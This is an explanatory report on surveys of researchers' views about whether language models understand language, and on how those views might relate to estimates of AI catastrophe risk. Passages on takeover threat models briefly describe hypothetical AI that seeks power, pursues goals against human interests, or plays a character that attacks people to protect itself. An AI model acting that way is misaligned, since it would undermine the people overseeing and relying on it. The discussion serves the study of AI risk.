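# Survey evidence on views of language model understanding and estimates of AI risk

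## Two beliefs and how surveys compare them

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People disagree about whether these programs understand the language they produce. They also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or harm on the scale of a nuclear war. People who think a model only predicts text might also worry less about AI. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises a similar worry, that picturing the models as parrots might dampen demand for regulating them. Surveys can test whether people's opinions follow this pattern. Settling whether the models understand language would not answer that question.

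A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls the core idea "astonishingly simple". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that the products people use involve more than this. Companies train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, then connect it to search, tools and stored memory.

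The dispute over whether language models understand starts with their training, which teaches them to predict the next word without any reference to what words mean. According to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), AI researchers generally agreed until recently that their systems did not understand data as humans do. That agreement ended when models became fluent. Sceptics point to models that scored well on tests by exploiting superficial clues. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument, but researchers found that words such as "not" gave away the answer. When they removed the clue, BERT dropped to roughly random guessing. The other side replies that learning to predict well may lead a model to pick up facts about the world. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes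 a model trained to play the board game Othello, inside which researchers found a representation of the game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings about space and time in Meta's Llama 2 models, but holds that they do not settle whether a model understands in the human sense. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that such findings do undermine the view that models merely imitate, but only together with a theory of what understanding is. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "understanding" means.

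### Four deflationary claims

A deflationary view holds that a language model is less than it seems. Lin collects slogans for this view, including "glorified autocomplete" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Someone who repeats one may be denying that the models understand, that they lead to general intelligence, that they have goals, or that they are conscious. These are different claims, and survey designers word questions about them differently.

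*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that language models do not understand language. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent, or whatever the speaker wants to get across or get done with it, and it defines understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. Text contains only *e*, so a system that learns from text alone has no data from which to learn the pairing. The paper illustrates this with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, each alone on an island. The octopus learns to predict the replies, cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. It has never connected the word "stick" with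 a stick, and listening for longer would not help it do so.

Bender and Koller limit the argument to systems that learn only from text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with images or other links to the world. Developers now often train on more than text, so denying that a current chatbot understands goes beyond what the 2020 argument proves. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) and describes a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes Bender and a co-author restating this claim that year, and rejects it on the ground that learning language by prediction has turned out to work.

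A second deflationary claim is that language models are not a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a 2022 essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The same essay credits the systems with "a shallow understanding", so Browning and LeCun reject this path to AGI but grant a little of the understanding that Bender and Koller deny. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether huge systems of statistical correlations could produce abilities that do the same job as human understanding. Someone who answers yes can expect AGI from models that they think understand nothing.

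Whether AI has goals is also a separate question from whether it understands. The tool view is the belief that future AI will have no goals of its own; the agent view is that it will develop drives, such as a drive to preserve itself. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, one of whom wrote that current language models have "a broad understanding" but "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Lin's account of deployed systems makes it reasonable to hold the opposite position, that a model merely predicts words but the system around it will pursue a task. Software can treat a model's output as an instruction, carry it out and feed the result back in as new text, and this loop can work as a controller that makes decisions even though every step is next-token prediction. Field's item on the tool view is about "future AIs" in general,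 so an answer to it need not express any opinion about today's language models.

The denial of consciousness is the belief that a language model has no subjective experience. In public argument, people often deny consciousness and understanding together. Mitchell and Krakauer cite an AI researcher who credited conversational models both with understanding many concepts and with "making strides towards consciousness". They also report the standard reply to both claims, the Eliza effect, which is that people tend to attribute a mind to any machine with a hint of humanlike language, as they did with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. But a person can hold that a language model understands English and feels nothing, just as few people suppose that a chess program feels anything, though it picks moves in order to win. Lin comes near this position, since he grants that the models are substantially competent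 at tasks but denies that they have humanlike minds.

### Two forms of risk estimate

Some surveys ask for the probability, in per cent, that AI will cause a particular disaster. AI researchers call this probability "p(doom)", and Field cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, for LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An estimate means little unless it specifies the outcome and the period, since extinction by 2100 and "a very bad result" at any time are different events. The 2023 AI researcher survey, which the AI Impacts project ran among 2,778 authors, asked for probabilities of this kind.

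Other surveys offer a statement and ask whether the respondent agrees. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software, whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" has no fixed probability, so two people who both put the chance at 2% may answer differently, one agreeing because 2% is far too high to ignore and the other disagreeing because it is small. A person whose estimate rises from 10% to 40% may also give the same answer both times, so nobody can convert the share of people who agree into an average probability. Field used the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", which invites a comparison with what other people are saying.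 Someone who puts the chance at 5% could agree because they have often heard estimates of 50%.

Neither form of the risk question measures concern about smaller harms. Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who deny that language models understand language, warned that generated text could spread stereotypes and help extremists recruit. They also described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A respondent with these worries might still give a very low risk estimate, because the question was about nuclear war or extinction.

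### Scales, ranks and what a correlation of 0.3 looks like

Agree/disagree questions offer only a few answers. Michael and colleagues offered four (agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree) and left out a neutral one to make people take a side. Field offered five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from "weakly agree" to "agree" is as big as the step from "weakly disagree" to "weakly agree".

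Rank correlation gets round this by using only the order. Suppose five people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that language models understand language, and that their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their probabilities of catastrophe, in the same order, are 0.1%, 5%, 1%, 10% and 50%, which rank as 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Spearman's formula takes the gap *d* between each person's two ranks, squares the gaps and adds them up:

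ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared gaps add up to 2 and *n* is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the last person moved from 50% to 99%, ρ would stay at 0.9, which is useful when a few people give extreme probabilities. The short formula assumes no two people give the same answer. Ties occur on any real agreement scale, and software handles them by averaging the tied ranks. A value of +1 means the two orders match perfectly, 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

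Correlations in opinion surveys are rarely close to 0.9. Among the questions on different topics that Michael and colleagues compared, the strongest correlation was 0.43. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the usual range. In it, half of the respondents think language models understand and half doubt it, and half of all respondents call an AI catastrophe plausible.

| Rank correlation | Doubters who call a catastrophe plausible | Crediters who call a catastrophe plausible | 95% interval with 100 respondents | 95% interval with 330 respondents |
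|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% | −0.10 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 65% | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

Each correlation in the table can be read as how often you would correctly guess whether someone finds an AI catastrophe plausible, knowing only whether they think language models understand. A coin toss would be right half the time. You would be right 55% of the time with a correlation of 0.1, 65% with 0.3, and 75% with 0.5. Even at 0.5, a quarter of the people in each group go against the pattern. The percentages differ somewhat when the answers split less evenly, so the table is only a rough gauge.

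The last two columns give 95% confidence intervals. A survey reaches a sample of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different correlation. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated random samples, would include the true value 95 times in 100. If the interval includes zero, as both intervals for a correlation of 0.1 do, the data are compatible with no link. Michael and colleagues analysed 327 respondents and put the threshold for statistical significance at a correlation of 0.11, which is close to the result of this calculation. A sample the size of Field's would usually be too small to distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from zero.

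The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A larger sample also doesn't make a vague question clearer.

A correlation across individuals can also point in the opposite direction from a difference between group averages. In a hypothetical survey of 100 linguists and 100 engineers, 30 linguists and 60 engineers credit language models with understanding, while 50 linguists and 30 engineers call a catastrophe plausible. The linguists are, on average, more doubtful about understanding and more worried about catastrophe. Yet within each profession, the people who credit the models with understanding could be the more worried ones. Among linguists, 18 of the 30 who credit the models with understanding might be worried (60%), compared with 32 of the 70 who doubt it (46%). Among engineers, the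 figures might be 22 of 60 (37%) and 8 of 40 (20%). With both professions combined, 44% of those who credit the models with understanding would be worried, compared with 36% of those who doubt it.

A correlation across people also does not show that one belief causes the other. Years of reading about AI safety might raise both a person's opinion of the models and their estimate of the danger, or someone already afraid of AI might be more likely to think it has a mind. To find out whether doubting that models understand lowers risk estimates, researchers would have to randomly vary people's views of understanding and then ask about risk. Field gave his respondents randomly chosen readings, but most of these were arguments about the dangers of technology, and the shifts in opinion were too small to establish an effect.

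## Why doubting understanding might lower a risk estimate, and why it might not

Someone who thinks that language models understand nothing has a reason to expect less danger from AI only if several other beliefs connect the two. Written out as steps, the reasoning runs:

1. An AI catastrophe requires a system that can plan competently towards an outcome people would try to prevent.
2. Competent planning requires understanding.
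3. Language models do not understand, and more data will not change this.
4. No other route to a system that understands is near.
5. So an AI catastrophe is improbable.

The conclusion follows only if steps 2 and 3 use "understanding" in the same sense and "near" covers the whole period the survey asks about. Someone who expects a new kind of AI in 2060, for example, cannot use this argument to justify a low risk estimate for the whole century.

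The philosopher John Searle defended a strict version of step 1. In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines more capable than people, he dismissed the idea of computers rising up to kill us "all by themselves". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his claim that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". But Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they recognise as human, so he was ruling out only one kind of catastrophe.

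Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two paths to human extinction. On one, AI adopts goals that conflict with human interests, and writers who describe this path typically assume AGI. On the other, people cause the disaster by accident or misuse, for instance with AI-designed pathogens, which doesn't require assuming AGI. Step 1 fits only the first path. A defender can reply that killing everyone is far harder than killing millions, and might take a planner that seeks out survivors. Marcus concedes something close to this in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a 2023 essay about criminals and unreliable software, where he writes that "Many, many people could die", but perhaps not everyone. Step 1 is therefore easier to defend when a survey asks about extinction than when it asks about harm on the scale of a nuclear war.

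### Capability without understanding

Searle based his view on his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and sends out good answers without understanding a word. But Searle granted that a computer program might reproduce everything a human brain does outwardly. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström builds on that concession to argue that a machine could make a plan and carry it out, since both are outward behaviour, and still understand nothing in Searle's sense.

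Häggström gives the example of a chess program that tunes itself by playing against versions of itself. It may come to rate positions highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, and then steer towards them, although no programmer asked for this. He calls the result a "z-desire", short for zombie desire, and argues that the prefix makes no practical difference. Searle had considered this kind of reply. He agreed that behaviour is enough for flying aircraft or winning at chess, but held that we need fear a malicious motive only if it is real. He gave no good reason for treating the two cases differently. MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's argument and Bostrom's "scarcely intersect".

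Defenders of step 2 have a stronger argument if they focus on competence. Chess has fixed rules, and players can see the whole board. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper, argues that real-world planning requires judgement when information is missing or wrong, and that generative AI, which includes language models, cannot supply it. She cites research in which GPT-4, without significant human help, planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts. In another study, GPT-4 found a route on a grid in 10.3% of cases, and in 14.7% after researchers had it visualise the grid.

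GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures do not describe 2026 models. If a later model plans well, the sceptic must either concede that it understands something or give up the claim that planning requires understanding. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she still doubts that they understand as humans do. Anyone who agrees with her accepts that a system can perform this well without humanlike understanding, which weakens step 2.

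Other sceptics fully accept that the models are capable. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that these systems process text statistically without understanding any of the content. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises work by Yildirim and Paul, who credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that make useful predictions without any grounded grasp of concepts. Someone who wants to make a poison may need only useful predictions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them missing from regulators' watchlists. Few people would claim that the software understood what a poison is. A list of compounds is still a long way from a weapon, but not because the software lacks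 understanding.

Goals raise the same difficulty. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a language model has beliefs or goals of its own and describe it as playing characters. Its training text includes science fiction in which an AI attacks people to protect itself, so a suitable prompt can lead it to play that part. Once the character can send email, they write, the difference between playing at acting for itself and really doing so looks "a little moot". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar argument about AGI. Even an AGI that could not plan, and acted on habits learned in training, might seek power, because training reinforces useful habits and power is useful for most purposes. They call this argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive evidence. They also assume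 that AGI arrives, which steps 3 and 4 put in doubt.

The argument depends on what a person means by "understanding". If it means whatever lets a system foresee the results of its actions, step 2 is close to a truism, but the Chinese room no longer supports step 3, because the person in the room answers perfectly well. If it means grasping what words are about, the Chinese room supports step 3, but step 2 is no longer obvious. Bender and Koller's octopus supports the sceptic better than the Chinese room does, because not knowing what words mean leaves it unable to help the islander with the bear. That version of the argument predicts incompetence, so the performance of newer models can be evidence against it.

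### More data, or a different approach

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on whether the models understand. The book describes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison of a language model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A thicker dictionary would not help, which is why sceptics think more text will not help a language model. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) goes further and claims a "semi-formal proof" that language models cannot understand, however intelligent they seem. But if the result holds whatever a model does, it cannot be used to predict what models will do, so it is a weaker reason to lower a risk estimate.

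Critics of step 3 object to inferring a model's limits from its training task. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that a network learning to predict text learns "more and more aspects of the world". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a model a "next-token predictor" confuses levels of description, because at that level people are also predictors, of their next sensations. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes the more modest point that nobody knows which advanced abilities this training can produce. That uncertainty is also a reason to doubt anyone who is sure the abilities will emerge.

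Mitchell's answer is based on how models fail. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that adding an irrelevant detail to a school arithmetic problem, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, made every model they tested do substantially worse. Sutskever himself said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". These failures are good evidence that what models have learned is unlike what people know. But they don't limit how capable the next generation of models can be, and a system with odd gaps can still be very capable in other areas.

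Step 4 has fewer explicit defenders. *Large Language Models Understanding* says that progress towards humanlike understanding needs a "yet undiscovered" paradigm shift. Marcus wrote in 2023 that he did not see rapid self-improvement by machines "as an immediate possibility". Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make the strongest claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports their argument from complexity theory that building humanlike minds is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing it needs grows too fast for any realistic budget. Even if they are right, a system could be dangerous without resembling a human mind. No one knows when an undiscovered approach might be found, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to strong commercial incentives to build agents.

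The sceptic's best reply is the record of failed forecasts. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. These errors justify distrusting short timelines, but they are weak grounds for a near-zero probability over the rest of the century.

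### Unreliable systems in critical roles

A respondent who thinks that language models are unreliable pattern matchers, and that armed forces are building them into weapons control, could accept step 3 in full and raise her estimate of the danger because of it. Cummings reasons this way. Because generative AI fabricates answers, she wants governments to ban it from any part of weapon control until researchers can predict the fabrications. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns that using such models for targeting could turn conflicts into "indiscriminate lethal campaigns". She doubts that keeping a person in charge would help much, since people tend to defer to the machine's suggestion.

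People who don't hold a deflationary view can share part of this worry. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was explaining a limit that the Pentagon wanted removed. Marcus argues more generally that a system's danger comes mainly from its access to the world, and that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy a great deal with very little intelligence.

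AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) offers the best reply to the nuclear version. Language models in a King's College London study resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises, but the essay objects that no government is likely to put a model in that position. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. More importantly, the essay argues, leaders do not give away the biggest decision of their lives. Those are good reasons to discount the scenario of a chatbot launching missiles, although the essay's confidence about future leaders is a political judgement that nobody can test.

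The same essay still gives respondents reason to worry. It argues that AI makes a war started by humans more likely, because military systems will make errors, rival states will race each other, and AI-guided missiles may cut the time for judging an attack from 15–30 minutes to under ten. Whether such a war counts as an AI catastrophe depends on the survey question. Michael and colleagues asked about disasters caused by AI decisions, and a president who orders a launch after reading a fabricated report is a borderline case.

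### Misuse, and models that are easy to instruct

A respondent might think that language models understand people very well and are therefore easy to instruct. Much of the fear of runaway AI starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A system that understood what Midas meant would not have turned his food to gold. This respondent may credit the models with far more understanding than Cummings does and still give a lower probability of losing control. However, a system could know what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand his victims without sharing their goals.

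Obedience also makes misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI that reliably did what its operators wanted would give them enough power to dominate everyone else. They see a dilemma, because a disobedient AGI might itself take over. A respondent who finds the models easy to instruct should therefore lower their estimate of the risk of AI takeover and raise their estimate of the risk of misuse.

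However, people can misuse systems that understand nothing, such as the robots that Searle imagined and the drug-discovery software. Marcus, who thinks that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, feared in 2023 that terrorists using them for propaganda could help bring about a nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. He declined to give a probability beyond saying that "it's not 0%". He might well answer yes if a survey asked whether a catastrophe is plausible, but he might give a very small number if it asked for a probability.

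The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a sceptic who stresses present harms, has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument. They find no evidence for one of its premises, that talk of extinction drives investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom. The argument is about attention, so a person can accept it whatever probability they give to catastrophe. That person would probably also agree with Field's survey statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

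### What each version predicts for survey answers

A small model shows how these considerations combine. Let *u* be the probability a respondent gives to future AI having the kind of understanding that planning needs. If it does, let *t* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals; if it does not, take that chance as zero, as the five-step argument implies. Let *m*₁ be the chance of catastrophe through misuse if AI understands and *m*₀ the chance if it does not, and let *f*₁ and *f*₀ be the same for failures in critical roles. For small chances, simple addition is accurate enough, and the total risk *R* is:

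R = u(t + m₁ + f₁) + (1 − u)(m₀ + f₀)

Moving *u* from 0 to 1 changes the risk by t + (m₁ − m₀) − (f₀ − f₁). Understanding adds the risk of takeover (t) and may make AI more useful to people who want to do harm (m₁ − m₀), but it also prevents some mistakes (f₀ − f₁).

In an invented example, one respondent sets *t* at 4%, *m*₁ at 3%, *m*₀ at 1%, *f*₁ at 1% and *f*₀ at 2%. The formula becomes 3% plus 5 percentage points times *u*, so his estimate is 4% if he doubts understanding (*u* = 0.2) and 7% if he accepts it (*u* = 0.8). Another respondent, who worries mostly about weapons, sets *t* at 1% and *f*₀ at 9% and keeps the other values. Her estimate falls from 9% to 6% as *u* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If a sample held equal numbers of both kinds of people, with the same spread of views on understanding, the opposite slopes would cancel. The survey would then show no correlation, even though everyone's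 view of understanding affected their risk estimate.

The table gives the prediction for a sample in which most people reason the same way but differ in how much they think the models understand.

| How most respondents reason | Correlation between understanding and risk | Risk question that should show it |
|---|---|---|
| They accept all five steps | Positive | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control |
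| They think capability does not need understanding | Near zero | None; risk should instead follow expected capability or the arrival of AGI |
| They expect unreliable models in critical roles | Negative | Disaster on the scale of nuclear war from AI decisions |
| They expect people to misuse AI whatever it understands | Near zero, or positive if understanding makes a better accomplice | Mass death through weapons that AI helped people build |
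| They think models that understand are easy to instruct | Negative for loss of control, positive for misuse | Separate questions on loss of control and misuse |

These predictions also depend on the wording of the survey's understanding question. The five-step argument concerns future systems, so answers about whether a language model could ever understand should correlate with risk estimates more strongly than answers about today's chatbots. A respondent who rejects step 4 may answer no to both questions and still expect a different kind of AI to take over.

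## What researchers say about whether language models can understand language

The claim that language researchers are evenly split on whether language models understand language usually comes from the 2022 NLP survey. The survey's question was whether a language model could ever understand language, not whether the models of 2022 did, and several summaries omit this distinction.

Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared. They modelled it on the PhilPapers Surveys, which ask professional philosophers for their views on disputed questions in philosophy. Their target population was active researchers, defined as people who had written or co-written at least two papers in three years for the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main venues in NLP. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the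 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition, so the published results come from about 5% of the target population.

Those 327 are not a random sample. Michael and colleagues advertised on Twitter, emailed the ACL's members, sent personal invitations to 568 prolific authors and handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin. The largest group of respondents, 37%, heard about the survey on Twitter, compared with 21% through the ACL's email. Researchers who follow arguments on Twitter may think differently from those who don't, but nobody has measured in which direction. The sample also overrepresented the United States, where 58% of respondents lived but only 35% of the ACL's members. Americans agreed more often than Europeans that models could understand language, so a sample with the ACL's mix of countries would probably have agreed slightly less often.

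### What the 2022 question asked

Respondents read a statement that some generative model "trained only on text" could, "given enough" data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense".

Most of this wording makes it easier to agree. "Some" means a single model would be enough. "Could" and "given enough" set no limit on time or money, so the model might be one that nobody will ever afford. "In some non-trivial sense" allows for understanding far short of a human's. The exception is "trained only on text", which makes it harder to agree because it rules out cameras, robots and anything else that might connect words to the world.

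A researcher could therefore agree with the statement while believing that GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, understood nothing. Disagreeing is a much stronger position, because it means that no amount of text would ever be enough for a model to understand language. This is roughly what Bender and Koller argue, and it implies that GPT-3, which learned only from text, did not understand language.

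Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because they thought any definition would either settle the question in advance or strike some respondents as plainly wrong. They told respondents to use the word as they thought the research community should use it. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3–5% marked any of the understanding items as ill-posed.

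The scale had no neutral answer, so someone who thought "it depends, but probably not" was supposed to choose "weakly disagree". Respondents could decline to take a side by saying that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to answer, and the published percentages exclude them. The headline result therefore shows how many people leaned each way, and some of them may have leaned only slightly.

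### The results

Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a text-only model could understand language. With about 330 respondents, the 95% interval from random sampling error alone is roughly 46% to 56%, so the survey cannot show which side had the majority.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree. The average guess was 49%, and they concluded that researchers know the issue is controversial. That may be right, but an average near 50% is weak evidence for it, because respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and a person with no idea is likely to pick the middle one. When they asked about a different claim, that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, the average guess was 47%, but only 17% of respondents agreed.

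A second statement was the same except that the model also had access to other kinds of data, such as images or a robot's sensors. Agreement rose to 67%, above the 60% that respondents had predicted. So at least about 16% of respondents thought that text alone would never be enough but that text combined with other data might be, which is the exception Bender and Koller allowed. The remaining 33% rejected both kinds of model, which goes further than Bender and Koller's argument. The survey did not ask for reasons, but these respondents must have had some other one, perhaps a belief that understanding requires a body, a living brain or consciousness.

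Only 36% agreed with the third statement, that text-only tests could, even in principle, show how well a model understands language; respondents had predicted that 47% would. Since 51% thought a text-only model could understand language, at least 15% must have believed that a model might learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could show how well it understood. The 64% who disagreed with the third statement would have no reason to change their minds about understanding because later models scored better on written tests, so it is risky to assume that opinion has moved in step with test results since 2022.

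### How "could" became "do"

Some of the confusion began with the survey paper itself. In the abstract of the published version, Michael and colleagues write that respondents split in half on "whether language models understand language". Their charts label the item "LMs understand language", and a table of opinions that tend to go together has "LMs do understand language". Respondents saw only the full statement, which includes "could" and "given enough data", so a reader who skims the abstract and the charts will wrongly think the finding is about existing models.

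Press coverage added further changes. The Decoder's news article *Where AI researchers agree* describes the question as whether "models like GPT-3" could understand language with enough data and computing power. This keeps the word "could" but replaces "some possible model" with a particular family of models. The article then reports that 49% "see no signs of this". Someone who saw no signs of understanding in 2022 could still have agreed with the statement, while the 49% who disagreed were making the much stronger claim that signs would never appear. The Decoder also says the sample was 480 people, or 5% of the field, but the 5% refers to the 327 people whose answers Michael and colleagues analysed.

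Even researchers who study the same subject have loosened the wording of the 2022 item. A 2025 survey paper, discussed below, describes it as asking whether text-only models "could be said to" understand. Readers will naturally take that phrase to be about current models, whereas "could" in the original referred to what a future model might achieve.

The error matters because a researcher can think that some text-only model could understand language without thinking that GPT-3 did. If 49% denied that any text-only model could ever understand language, at most 51% could consistently have said that GPT-3 did. The true figure might have been 40% or 5%, and the 2022 survey gives no way to tell.

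### Asking about "now" and "in theory" separately

Answers to the two questions can differ widely, as one small survey shows. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models have knowledge "empirically, in practice, now" and whether they can have it "in theory". Respondents could also say that they were undecided, that the question was unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. The table's last column combines these answers with any others.

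| Group | Question | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Do they know things now? | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Computer scientists | Can they, in theory? | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Philosophers | Do they know things now? | 11% | 54% | 35% |
| Philosophers | Can they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 43% |

The share of computer scientists who answered "yes" rose by 21 percentage points when the question changed from "now" to "in theory", and the share of philosophers more than doubled. If the NLP researchers of 2022 had drawn the distinction in the same proportion as these computer scientists, about 30% would have said that a model did understand, compared with the 51% who said one could. This is only a guess, because knowledge is not the same as understanding and the sample was small. It included only about 38 computer scientists, so the 21-point rise represents about eight people.

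As the "neither" column shows, between a quarter and two fifths of each group declined to say yes or no when the form gave them several ways to do so. Michael and colleagues offered fewer ways to decline and urged people to lean one way, so many of their respondents may have been less sure than the 51–49 split suggests.

Fierro and colleagues also show why leaving a word such as "know" undefined causes trouble. They tested whether Llama 3, a model made by Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, which is a contradiction. On a strict definition, which requires a person's other beliefs to be consistent with what they know, Llama 3 does not know that platypuses are mammals. On a looser definition, which requires only that a belief lead to correct predictions most of the time, it does. It also meets a third definition,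 which requires a justification, because it gave a sound explanation when the researchers asked it to explain its answer step by step. People who agree on everything the model did could therefore still answer a survey differently. Philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. Just over half of the computer scientists, for example, accepted that a true belief counts as knowledge, while about half of the philosophers rejected this.

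### A survey about current systems

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked about the systems people were using. They advertised the survey on Bluesky, LinkedIn and academic mailing lists, and collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Their respondents came from a wider range of fields than the 2022 respondents, including neuroscience, psychology and philosophy, although NLP and machine learning were among the largest groups. Most worked in universities in Europe or North America.

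The survey's main question was whether current systems based on language models are intelligent. About 29% agreed and 71% disagreed, on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When asked about future systems built on similar technology, 40% agreed. Respondents also picked everything they considered intelligent from a list. More people chose ants than chose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only amoebas and a few other kinds of machine were chosen less often than chatbots.

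About 23% of senior researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 56% of students, so the overall figure depends heavily on who replied. Computational linguists, the group closest to the 2022 respondents, were among the most sceptical, with about 86% disagreeing that current systems are intelligent.

This evidence is about intelligence, which is a poor stand-in for understanding. Højer and colleagues asked respondents which abilities on a list matter for intelligence. More than 80% chose generalisation (coping with new kinds of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning, but only 57% chose language understanding. Someone can therefore think that a chatbot understands English perfectly well but is not intelligent, because it cannot cope with anything new.

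The same list gives the closest thing to a question about whether current models understand language. Respondents marked the abilities that current systems lack, and 36% marked language understanding, using their own definitions of it. Højer and colleagues call this surprising and take it as a sign that fewer researchers deny that the models understand than in 2022, when opinion was evenly split.

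The comparison does not show that opinion changed between 2022 and 2024. By late 2024 ChatGPT worked with images as well as text, so the closest 2022 question is the one about models with access to data other than text. In 2022, 33% denied that such a model could ever understand language, and anyone who holds that view must also say that current systems lack understanding. If opinion had not changed, at least 33% should have marked understanding as absent in 2024. The actual figure was 36%, which is compatible with no change.

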